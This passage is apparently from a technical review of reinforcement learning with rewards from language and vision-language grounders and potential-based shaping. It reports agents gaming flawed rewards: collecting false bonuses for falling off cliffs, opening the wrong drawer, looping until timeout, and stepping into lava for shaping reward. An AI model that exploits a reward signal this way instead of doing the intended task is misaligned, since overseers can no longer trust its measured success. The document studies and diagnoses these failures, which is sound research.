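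The paper presents language rewards as potential-based, with a potential that counts completed subgoals, and concludes that they do not change the best policy. The experiments do not match that description. The simulated grounders give a reward of 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one, and the published settings clip language rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which would remove any deduction. Without deductions the rewards cannot cancel, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

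Huang and colleagues also argue that the agent should succeed eventually, because partial matches earn less in total than full ones. That would be right without discounting, but with their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.5 now is worth as much as a reward of 1 received 69 steps later. If taking the partial reward rules out the full one, the partial reward may well be the better choice.

### Rewards for falling off cliffs

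In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues switched to grounders built on CLIP and added two environments. In Minigrid, the agent has to touch objects in the right order across several rooms and receives a reward of 1 only after completing the whole sequence. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game. The 2024 paper also reprints the simulated results from 2023, so it does not independently confirm them.

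Besides negating and reordering instructions, the team tested truncated pairs, matching a recording of one action with an instruction that asked for two, and a recording of two actions with an instruction that asked for one. They also played recordings backwards. The mismatched pairs still received high scores, even though the team had used similar pairs as negative examples in training.

Huang and colleagues then recorded where the agents earned language rewards during training. In the room of Montezuma's Revenge where the agent has to fetch a key and leave, it earned them over large areas, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the grounders often rewarded the agent too early and often failed to detect that it had reached a goal. Huang and colleagues attribute the missed goals to Minigrid's abstract shapes, which do not resemble the photographs CLIP was trained on.

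The table lists the scores. One grounder uses only the latest frame, while the other uses changes in the scene over recent frames. DEIR is an exploration bonus for novel observations. BiMI is the team's proposed remedy.

| Rewards added to PPO | Minigrid | Montezuma's Revenge | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 0.151 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 55.5 | 0.174 | 19.7 |
| Latest-frame grounder | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.4 |
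| Recent-changes grounder | 19.4 | 0.150 | 10.8 |
| Latest-frame grounder + DEIR | 17.3 | 0.176 | 10.4 |
| Recent-changes grounder + DEIR | 30.9 | 0.178 | 11.8 |
| Latest-frame grounder with BiMI | 37.5 | 0.162 | 7.95 |
| Recent-changes grounder with BiMI | 33.6 | 0.156 | 9.42 |
| Latest-frame grounder with BiMI + DEIR | 57.7 | 0.267 | 11.0 |
| Recent-changes grounder with BiMI + DEIR | 56.2 | 0.279 | 13.1 |

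The evidence of harm is clearest in Minigrid, where adding language rewards reduced plain PPO's score from 24.9 to 12.4 or 19.4. The score of the agent with DEIR fell further, from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9. In Montezuma's Revenge, language rewards made almost no difference without BiMI.

The Crafter scores are harder to interpret. Agents trained with these grounders did much worse than plain PPO, even though about 98% of the matches the grounders reported on held-out Crafter recordings were correct. This may be another case of a grounder that is accurate on stored data but harmful in training, though the team acknowledges that the instructions themselves held the agents back. The agents were given a fixed list of instructions for finding a diamond, with no advice on what to do when a zombie attacks, so they might have done badly even with a perfect grounder.

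The score averages the agent's success rates on the individual instructions, so it measures how reliably the agent carries out the steps rather than how much of the base reward it earns. An agent that took a shortcut to the goal would lose points.

### False positives against false negatives

Huang and colleagues also tested whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. They started from an oracle, a program that rewards the agent for exactly the right subgoals. One version left out some percentage of those rewards. Another kept all of them but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations. The added rewards reduced the final score more than the missing ones did.

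This supports their hypothesis, but the two versions do not contain equal amounts of error. A room has far more locations than subgoals, so 10% of the map may hold dozens of false rewards, while 10% of the subgoals may be a single missing one. With a plain bonus, the harm from false negatives is also limited, because even if the grounder misses everything, the agent still has the base reward and any exploration bonus it already had. With a potential, the harm has no such limit, as the undervalued a1 in the cup example showed, so the result applies only to plain bonuses.

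To explain the asymmetry, Huang and colleagues use a framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2021. The designer supplies a *heuristic* h(s), an estimate of the best return available from state s. The agent receives

r + (1 − β)γh(s')

at each step and discounts later rewards by βγ instead of γ. With β = 1 the agent faces the original task. With β = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that.

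The true return that the agent loses then has two sources. One is imperfect learning of the altered task. The other, called the *bias*, comes from altering the task and remains even if the agent learns perfectly. Cheng and colleagues proved that the bias is at most (1 − β)γ × (A + B), where

A = the expected sum of (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹[V*(s_t) − h(s_t)] along the best policy's path,

B = the expected sum of γᵗ⁻¹[h(s_t) − Ṽ(s_t)] along the learned policy's path.

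V* is the best return from a state in the original task, and Ṽ is the best return in the altered task. Underestimates increase A, but if h is never negative, A is largest when h is zero everywhere. Overestimates increase B, which depends on the states the agent itself visits. Because the agent is drawn towards overestimated states, these errors can accumulate. B cannot be positive if the heuristic is *pessimistic*, meaning that in every state some action satisfies r + γh(s') ≥ h(s). A single false positive can violate this condition.

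In the cup example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the weight on the heuristic and the new discount factor are both 0.45. If the grounder misses all progress, h is zero everywhere, but the red path still returns 0.45² = 0.2025 and the orange path returns 0. If h is 0.9 at b1 and zero elsewhere, the orange path returns 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and becomes the best choice. The agent then loses 0.81 in true return, all of it due to bias.

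Huang and colleagues treat the larger bound as a reason for slower learning, but a loss that remains after perfect learning means the goal has changed. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by raising β to 1 during training, which restores the original task by the end. The argument is also limited as an explanation of the experiments, because a larger upper bound on the bias does not prove a larger bias, and the published training procedure adds the language reward without making the reduction in the discount factor that the framework requires.

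### A remedy with mixed results

BiMI replaces the stream of small rewards with a single payment for each instruction. The agent receives it when the grounder's score passes a threshold, which the team set so that about 90% of known correct examples would pass. The payment is

max(1 − p, 0),

where p is the share of time steps at which the grounder judged the instruction fulfilled under the previous version of the policy. If the grounder keeps reporting that the agent is climbing a ladder, whatever it is doing, that instruction soon pays very little.

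In the cup example, BiMI would reduce the harm but not remove it. Suppose the grounder reports a match only at b1, which accounts for one of the two steps on an orange trip. If the agent makes a share q of its trips to the orange cup, p is q/2 and the bonus is 1 − q/2. An agent that never went to the orange cup could get a bonus of 1 by going there, which is more than the 0.81 for red. If it always went there, the bonus would drop to 0.5 and red would be better. An agent that adjusted gradually would move towards q = 0.38, where the two routes are worth the same, and would keep fetching the wrong cup on 38% of its trips.

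The largest gains were in Minigrid, where BiMI tripled the score of the latest-frame grounder and raised both grounders above plain PPO. But DEIR alone scored 55.5 there, and adding language with BiMI raised this only to 57.7 or 56.2. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI achieved little by itself, but with DEIR it scored 0.267 and 0.279, compared with 0.174 for DEIR alone.

In Crafter, BiMI made both grounders worse. The agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for anything it does often. All Crafter agents with language rewards scored below plain PPO. The paper's headline improvements of 67% and 22% are averages of the large gains in Minigrid and these losses.

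### Slower learning or a different goal

The 2024 study trained agents for 1 million frames on Minigrid and Crafter and 8 million on Montezuma's Revenge. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that mastering Montezuma's Revenge takes about a billion frames. As with Müller and Kudenko's direct-reward agent, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the agents were learning slowly or learning the wrong goal.

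The way the rewards were combined quite plausibly changed the agent's goal. Before BiMI, the program added the similarity score to the agent's reward at every step until the total for the current instruction reached 2.0, then moved on to the next instruction. Completing the task earned a reward of 1. A scaling factor reduced the language reward, but unless it was below about a half, one instruction could earn the agent more than the entire task, and Montezuma's Revenge had 97 instructions. ELLA's rule would require all the bonuses together to total less than the reward for the slowest success.

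Discounting makes false bonuses even more attractive. The discount factor in Minigrid was 0.95, so completing a sequence after 50 steps is worth only about 0.08 at the start, and even a small false bonus near the starting point may be worth a detour. Because the bonus for each instruction is capped, the best policy may be to collect the false bonuses and then finish the task late. If collecting them makes the task impossible to finish, the best policy may never complete it.

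The latest-frame grounder is called Pixl2R in the 2024 paper, but its reward is the similarity score itself, whereas Goyal's team used the discounted change in the score. Its poor result in Minigrid is therefore evidence against adding a similarity score as a plain bonus, but we can infer little from it about potential-based shaping with the same grounder.

The contrast between LEARN and the 2023 classifier also suggests that the form of the reward matters. Both teams trained on the same clips from the same game. With LEARN's potential-based rewards, learning slowed on one of 15 tasks, and no final policy was significantly worse. With the 2023 classifier's clipped rewards, the success rate fell from 100% to 16.7%. But the tasks, grounders and baseline agents also differed, so the form of the reward may explain only part of the gap. A fair test would change only that form, and a MiniGrid experiment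 with a non-potential control comes closer to this.

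## Experiments in which language supplies the whole reward

If an agent's only reward is a grounder's score and the grounder has misread the goal, the score should keep rising during training while true success stays flat or falls. Researchers can detect this only if they have a measure of success that the agent never receives, such as the objects' final positions in the simulator or a person's judgment of a video.

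### Rewards learned from examples of success

AGILE, an early system of this kind, trained the grounder and the agent together. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, tested it in a grid world where the agent moves coloured blocks to satisfy one of 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The grounder is a classifier that learns to separate known goal states from states the agent has visited. The agent earns a reward of 1 in any state to which the classifier assigns a probability above 0.5 of being a goal.

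During the first 20 million steps, the classifier's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%. The agent still eventually succeeded in 99.5% of episodes and learned faster than a standard agent trained on the true reward. A true-reward agent with an extra training task reached 99.9%. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early false positives helped by giving the agent easy rewards, which became rarer as the classifier improved.

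The false positives probably did no lasting harm, because an agent that exploits one keeps returning to the same state, and every visit adds that state to the classifier's examples of failure. A competent agent also visits true goal states, so the team used only the lowest-scoring quarter of visited states as examples of failure. When they used a larger share, performance declined after 100 to 200 million steps.

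They also froze a trained classifier and made all red squares immovable. The agent's success rate on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52%, and further training on the frozen classifier's rewards raised it to 69.3%. The remaining failures could be due to the classifier or to the harder physics.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would make demonstrated behaviour the best choice. Each update changes the parameters of the reward in proportion to

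Σ [ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ*(s, a)] ∇r(s, a, ℓ),

where ρ_demo is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, ρ* is how often the best policy under the current reward would do so, and ∇r is the direction that raises the reward for that step. If the reward overrates a place, the best policy goes there more often than the demonstrator does, and the update lowers the reward.

Fu and colleagues argued that "go to the fruit bowl" describes the same goal in every house, even though the route differs. So they reused the learned reward in new houses and let an agent learn the route by reinforcement learning. Of their 1,413 tasks, 173 took place in simulated houses that were absent from training. They report that the rewards transferred to these houses, whereas a policy that turned commands directly into actions did poorly. Grounding the commands was easier than it would be for a real robot, because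 the images came with every object labelled by category. A new house also has no demonstrations, so nothing would correct the learned reward if it were too high for some object there.

### CLIP as the only source of reward

With large vision-language models, researchers no longer needed examples of success, but they also lost the corrections that came with those examples. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid on the CLIP similarity between a camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per pose and counted each as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

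| Pose | Success rate | Suspected cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each | None |
| Hands on hips | 64% | Too similar to ordinary standing for CLIP |
| Arms crossed | 0% | Too similar to ordinary standing for CLIP |
| Standing on one leg | 0% | Possibly impossible, because the simulated feet are round |

For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the policy with the highest CLIP score from four training runs. If CLIP had scored a wrong posture that the humanoid could reach above the correct one, this selection would have favoured the wrong posture. The five perfect results are therefore fairly good evidence that CLIP's errors on those poses did not change the goal.

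On the kneeling task, the success rate was 0% with each of three smaller CLIP models and 100% with the largest, although the agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels improved smoothly with model size. A gradual reduction in error can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, as in the cup example, where lowering the orange cup's score from 0.73 to 0.71 restores the right goal. The smaller models may also have failed because their signal was too noisy to learn from. Realistic rendering also helped. The success rate for kneeling rose from 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera to 91% with more natural colours, and then to 100% with a better camera angle.

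Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, made CLIP choose between goals. They converted its similarities into the probability that an image **v** shows the goal **l** rather than any other goal **l'** on a fixed list:

p = exp(cos(**v**, **l**)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(**v**, **l'**)/τ)

The sum covers every goal on the list, including **l**, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect p. When p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

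This method depends on having the right alternatives on the list. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a picture of the orange cup has a similarity of 0.28 to "a red cup", 0.30 to "an orange cup" and 0.20 to "a green plate". If all three are on the list, p for the red cup is about 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly rejects the picture. If the list contains only the red cup and the green plate, p rises above 0.99 and the agent is rewarded for the wrong cup.

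A stricter threshold usually raises *precision*, the share of rewarded states that fulfil the instruction, but lowers *recall*, the share of fulfilling states that earn the reward. On recordings from Playhouse, a simulated home, Baumli and colleagues found that this trade-off improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Agents trained with the larger models also earned higher true returns.

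CLIP's reward and the true return rose together during training, with a persistent gap between them, both in Playhouse, where the agent had to find, lift and place objects, and on a simulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. Within the training budget, the true return never fell while CLIP's reward kept rising. The gap may overstate CLIP's errors, because the true return was measured on tasks held out from training.

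### Success detectors that accept an unfinished task

A newer VLM can be asked directly whether the robot has completed its task. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a model for this in 2023 but, as Rocamonde and colleagues point out, did not use it to train policies by reinforcement learning. It was therefore unclear how accurate such a detector would remain once an agent was optimising for its answers.

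In one simulated task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, and its only reward came from a vision-language model's (VLM's) judgment of whether it had succeeded. The VLM often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose but true success stayed at zero.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the VLM as it is. Another VLM studies a few demonstrations, along with the detector's mistakes on them, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it increases

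true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate.

On a can-moving task, the detector originally accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all the finished ones. The optimised wording reduced these rates to zero and 68.8%. True positives count for so little in this formula that a detector that rejected every clip would have scored 1.000, close to the chosen wording's 1.007. The search sometimes got stuck on such a detector, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

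The new wording scores slightly worse on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (0.688 compared with 0.739), but agents trained with it succeeded more often. The analysis based on J assumes that errors are random, and these were not. A robot can learn to collect a false reward for an unfinished task in every episode, whereas missing a third of the true successes only makes the correct reward less frequent.

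Gumbsch and colleagues measured the false-positive rate of zero on the same demonstrations they used to choose the wording. An expert's unfinished attempts don't include many of the mistakes a learning robot makes, so the rate during training was probably higher. The new wording still raised success by up to 40% on four Meta-World tasks, and on one of them the agent performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-defined reward, while the original wording produced a substantially weaker policy.

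One optimised instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM perceived it that way. The incorrect word led to more accurate rewards, so a person can't always tell from the text whether an instruction will work.

Detectors can also make fine distinctions. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes pairs of episodes in which the robot moved in nearly the same way but only one succeeded, because of a small difference in the object's state. The VLM distinguished between them. That system also rewarded exploration, so language was not its only source of reward.

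### General-purpose reward models for robots

Recent projects have trained VLMs to grade robots. Lee and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter grader, RoboReward 8B, to train a physical robot arm on two tasks absent from the grader's training data. They compared it with a human grader and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
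|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The grader that was more accurate on recordings also trained the better policy. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a grader's accuracy and the success of the agents it trained. Low average error was a useful predictor on these tasks, although it does not guarantee low regret. This may not hold in other settings, since Gumbsch and colleagues tried the same RoboReward approach on their Meta-World tasks and obtained almost no successes.

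A good overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a grader on more than a million robot and human trajectories. Some training examples paired a recording with an instruction for a different task and set the correct progress to zero, which should have taught the grader to give no credit for competent behaviour that doesn't match the instruction.

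In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer stood partly open as a distractor. Before fine-tuning, the robot's policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with different rewards and used the simulator to check which drawer the robot had opened.

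| Reward during training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, training with Robometer appeared to be working. The problem carried over to a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the true reward.

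Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer on average. Before training, it gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all episodes was only 0.32, because most failures achieved little and scored low. To explain why both outcomes became more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives a trajectory x with reward r(x) a probability proportional to

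π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

As a rough illustration, suppose β is 0.5 and every episode receives the average score for its type of outcome. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures fall from 69% to 47%. The correct drawer's 0.03 higher score makes little difference while there are many low-scoring failures to replace.

This misgrounding resembles an error that Shang and colleagues identified, in which a bad outcome scores above the current average but below the best outcome. Such an error can mislead training without changing which policy is best. In the illustration, lowering β makes training more aggressive and would eventually favour the correct drawer, but β would have to fall to about 0.014 before successes outnumbered wrong-drawer failures ten to one.

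Real scores also vary within each type of outcome, and strong optimisation favours whatever scores highest. In two runs with a more restricted kind of policy, the grounder's errors did produce the classic sign of a misread goal, as wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and the success rate fell.

In another task, similar to the cup example, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a cube of a similar red nearby. In one arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of episodes in which the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the same training reduced that share from 18% to zero and raised success above 80%. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. An agent can therefore carry out an instruction correctly for reasons that have little to do with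 the instruction.

Luo and colleagues removed most of the problem by changing the images. After each episode, the program returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the scene again and used Robometer to score the new images. Success on the drawer task then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. But this repair requires a simulator during training, and somebody has to specify which object the instruction names, which is the same link between words and objects that Robometer got wrong.

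### Rewards that a language model writes as code

A language model can also translate the instruction into a program that calculates the reward. Liang and colleagues note that most of these programs need exact information about the state, such as object positions, which is often unavailable on a real robot.

With that information, a program won't mistake orange for red because of poor lighting. It can still refer to the wrong object or test the wrong condition, and it will then reward the same mistake in every episode. In the cup example, the program might check whether the gripper is holding the orange cup. A person can find such an error by reading the code before training begins, which is much harder with a neural network that scores images.

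### Whether false positives have become rarer

Newer grounders are more accurate overall, but no study in this group tracks the false-positive rate across model generations on the same tasks. Lee and colleagues' training reduced the average error of an 8-billion-parameter VLM from 0.89 to 0.67 of a grade, but that average includes scores that were too low as well as too high. Liang and colleagues report that Robometer was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier graders at distinguishing successful episodes from poorer ones. Gumbsch and colleagues' drop from 26.1% to zero is the most direct measurement, but it came from better wording, not a newer model.

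On the drawer task, the improvement did not extend to detecting the key error, opening the wrong drawer. Liang and colleagues' published recipe ends an episode when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In Luo and colleagues' tests, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of actual successes. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes where the robot opened the middle one.

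A standard accuracy check would have missed this. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 meaning chance. Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.85, but when the failures were restricted to wrong-drawer episodes, it was only 0.54. Those episodes made up about 17% of all failures. The rest were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of about 0.91, so the weighted average still looked good:

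0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

### Why many agents still learn the intended task

An imperfect grounder often leads to the right behaviour, because the intended behaviour only has to earn more reward than the alternatives the agent can find. The humanoid learned five poses, the Playhouse agents earned higher true returns as CLIP's reward rose, and the real robot learned to put the lid on the pot.

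Some of the experiments also made wrong goals less likely. A humanoid alone in a simulator can't choose the wrong object. Lee and colleagues started their robots from a policy learned from demonstrations, and Gumbsch and colleagues used demonstrations to speed up their robots' learning. Both gave the robots more guidance towards the intended behaviour than trial and error alone would. Training was also short, and Baumli and colleagues limit their finding about reward hacking to the training budget they used. These successes give little assurance that agents would learn the intended goal in a cluttered room or over much longer training.

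The experiments also can't show how much harm the same errors would have done in a shaping signal, because none of them includes an agent that receives the true reward plus potential-based shaping from the same grounder. Several do include an agent trained on the true reward, which shows how much worse an agent performs when it relies on the grounder instead.

Luo and colleagues' drawer task would be a good place to add the missing comparison. The simulator already supplies the true reward, and Robometer can estimate progress at every frame. If the theory holds, shaping with these estimates might lead the robot to the upper drawer early in training, but the true reward would still make the middle drawer the best choice.

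## Experiments on harm and failure during training

A robot that opens the wrong drawer a few hundred times before it settles on the right one loses only time, provided that opening the wrong drawer breaks nothing. But its mistakes would do harm if, in the cup example, the orange cup held hot coffee that spilled whenever the agent picked it up. In the slow version of that example, the agent with the misgrounded potential took about 80 episodes to switch to the red cup, and it went to the orange cup in about 76 of them. Without the shaping signal, it would have switched after about six episodes and three spills. The shaping signal leaves the best policy unchanged but leads to about 25 times as many spills.

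Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured a cost of this kind in simulation, and also found runs that never learned the task.

### A crossing with one opening

The two tasks come from MiniGrid and use a 9×9 grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner through a single opening in a line across the grid. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with less for a slower arrival, and each episode is limited to 324 steps. The agents had no memory, saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch of cells, and trained with PPO for 3 million steps.

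One potential was −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start, so it rises from −1 towards 0 as the agent approaches the goal. It ignores obstacles, so a cell next to a wall has a high value if the goal is just behind the wall. The other potential has the same form but counts steps along the shortest route around walls and lava. Both followed the exact potential-based formula, with the potential set to zero at terminal states.

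Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran ten seeds for each combination of reward, task and view, for a total of 160 runs. Before the runs, they registered 15 comparisons of learning speed and a test of whether shaping helps more when the view is smaller. All results on deaths and failed runs are exploratory, including those from a later experiment with a shifted potential.

The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and 0 for one that never does. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned.

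| Task and view | Sparse reward | With straight-line potential | With shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

In the registered comparisons, the shortest-path potential beat both alternatives on LavaCrossing with either view, although its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline with the 7×7 view (p = 0.0499). The sparse-reward agents struggled mainly to find the opening there, and this potential leads straight through it. The straight-line potential did not detectably help on any task, and it significantly slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view (p = 0.002), as expected of an inaccurate potential. The size of the view did not detectably change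 the benefit of shaping.

### Why shaped agents died more often

Shaping also led to more deaths early in training. This table gives the share of LavaCrossing episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Reward during training | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| With straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 |

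Khabibullaev and Dandekar had used the terminal-state rule to predict the increase. Lava is terminal, so its potential is zero, while every cell on the way to the goal has a negative potential. A step from cell s into lava therefore gives a shaping reward of γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s), which is positive. With the straight-line potential, this reward is 0.5 halfway to the goal, compared with about 0.12 for the best possible step towards the goal.

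The theorem still holds. From the same cell, an agent that walks on to the goal also collects 0.5 in discounted shaping rewards, but in small amounts along the way. Only the true reward makes the goal better than the lava, and an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet received any. Wiewiora's equivalence implies the same result for a simple Q-learner. Negative potentials act like low initial estimates for every state in which the episode continues, so after one death, the step into lava can have the highest estimate.

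The accurate potential raised deaths too, so inaccuracy is only part of the cause. The increase at 7×7 is small enough to be noise, but at 5×5 the share more than doubled. Shaping may also increase deaths by drawing the agent towards the lava, since the goal lies on the other side. Adding 1 to every non-terminal potential would help separate the two explanations, because the agent would then usually lose shaping reward for stepping into lava instead of earning it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only on SimpleCrossing, which has no lava.

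They also tried adding a warning to the potential by lowering the straight-line version by a further 0.118 in cells next to lava. Learning was no faster, and the share of deaths at 7×7 was 0.563, slightly higher than without the warning. Under the formula, a warning of this kind cannot punish the fatal step, because the agent loses reward when it enters the neighbouring cell and regains it when it steps into the lava. The opening is in the same line as the lava, so the warning also discourages the agent from taking the only way through.

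*Reward Machines* (2020) had described the same side effect in a simulated office, where an agent has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0, while waiting earns about 0.1. Shaping still helped ordinary Q-learning in two grid worlds. It made a hierarchical method worse, though the researchers could not establish why, and it did not help in continuous environments.

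### Runs that never learned

On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, although that potential points along the right route from every cell. In almost every episode of those three runs, the agent circled until time ran out. The other seven ended with success rates between 94% and 100%, and all ten sparse-reward runs learned the task.

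The difference between three failures and none could be due to chance. If three of the 20 runs were going to fail regardless of the reward, all three would fall in the same group about one time in five. The registered comparison of learning speed was not significant either (p = 0.22). On LavaCrossing the pattern was reversed: three of 20 sparse-reward runs failed, and none failed with the shortest-path potential.

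Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the small reward for standing still caused the failures. A positive potential slightly penalizes the agent for standing still, but this negative one gives it 0.01 per step at the starting distance, or 3.24 over 324 steps. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out earned 2.51 to 2.77 in total before discounting, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal.

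Discounting reverses the order. A timed-out episode returns at most 1, while reaching the goal in 20 steps returns about 1.78. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Individual steps around the loop can earn some, and the theorem fixes only the discounted sum. PPO learns from short stretches of experience with rescaled rewards, so small, steady shaping rewards might mislead it even though the full discounted return would not.

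To test this, the team added 1 to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. In two of ten runs the agent still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. The reward for standing still therefore cannot explain the failures by itself. The network that estimates returns may have been unable to infer the effect of the potential from such a small view, or rescaling the rewards may have interfered. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither possibility, so the cause remains unknown.

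### The same distances as a plain bonus

The study also included a control that rewarded every move towards the goal, measured in a straight line, and deducted nothing for moves away from it:

F = max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)).

Agents failed to learn in all 20 runs with this bonus (ten on each task with the 7×7 view). They moved back and forth, collecting the bonus each time they approached the goal. In the registered comparisons, they learned significantly worse than agents given the same distances in potential-based form. On SimpleCrossing, the area under the success curve was 0.00 with this bonus and 0.90 with the potential-based form.

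This was probably a change of goal and not just slow learning. An episode that timed out earned between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, or about 3.3 after discounting if the bonuses were spread evenly over the episode. Walking to the goal in 20 steps returns only about 1.7, including the bonuses on the way. The true reward was correct throughout, and the distances, tasks and learning algorithm were the same as in the potential-based runs. This makes the comparison a much cleaner test of the form of the reward than LEARN or the classifier-based bonus in Montezuma's Revenge.

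These agents had the lowest death rate on LavaCrossing, with 7.7% of early episodes ending in lava. An agent can therefore have few accidents and still fail the task completely.

### The best policy and the policy that training delivers

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a training run may run out of budget before the algorithm reaches that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes basing the shaping potential on a language model's judgments. It warns that a bad potential can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment, but leaves testing how its own potential affects learning speed to future work.

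The failures on SimpleCrossing are consistent with the theorem. The best policy was still to walk to the goal, but three runs did not find it. Ng, Harada and Russell considered policies that observe the full state, and these agents saw only part of the grid. But the shaping rewards telescope along every path, whatever the agent can see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping therefore changes the difference between any two policies' returns only by a small amount due to the time limit, at most about 0.08 for potentials between −1 and 0.

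Runs can differ partly because of chance in the updates. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged but can increase its variance. Shaping subtracts the potential Φ(s) from the return that follows each state. This removes variation and makes the updates more precise if Φ(s) is close to the return the agent can expect, but adds noise if Φ(s) is unrelated to it. Algorithms such as PPO also rely on a learned estimate of future reward, which has to adjust to the potential before the shaping rewards cancel properly.

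### More potentials that hindered learning

Even a perfect potential can leave an agent stuck if the potential's values do not suit the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learner a potential based on the exact distance to the goal in an empty grid world, where the only reward came at the goal. They tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and added various constants to the potential. For each initial estimate, only one of the constants led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The other constants had the same effect as initial estimates that are too high or too low.

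In a second version, the agent lost 1 point per step. The constant that suited this reward set the potential to about -20, so any final state earned a shaping reward of about 20, even when the episode ended only because of the time limit. Some runs kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. The mechanism was the same as with the lava, although this square was harmless. Runs with this constant either learned very quickly or failed to learn within the training budget.

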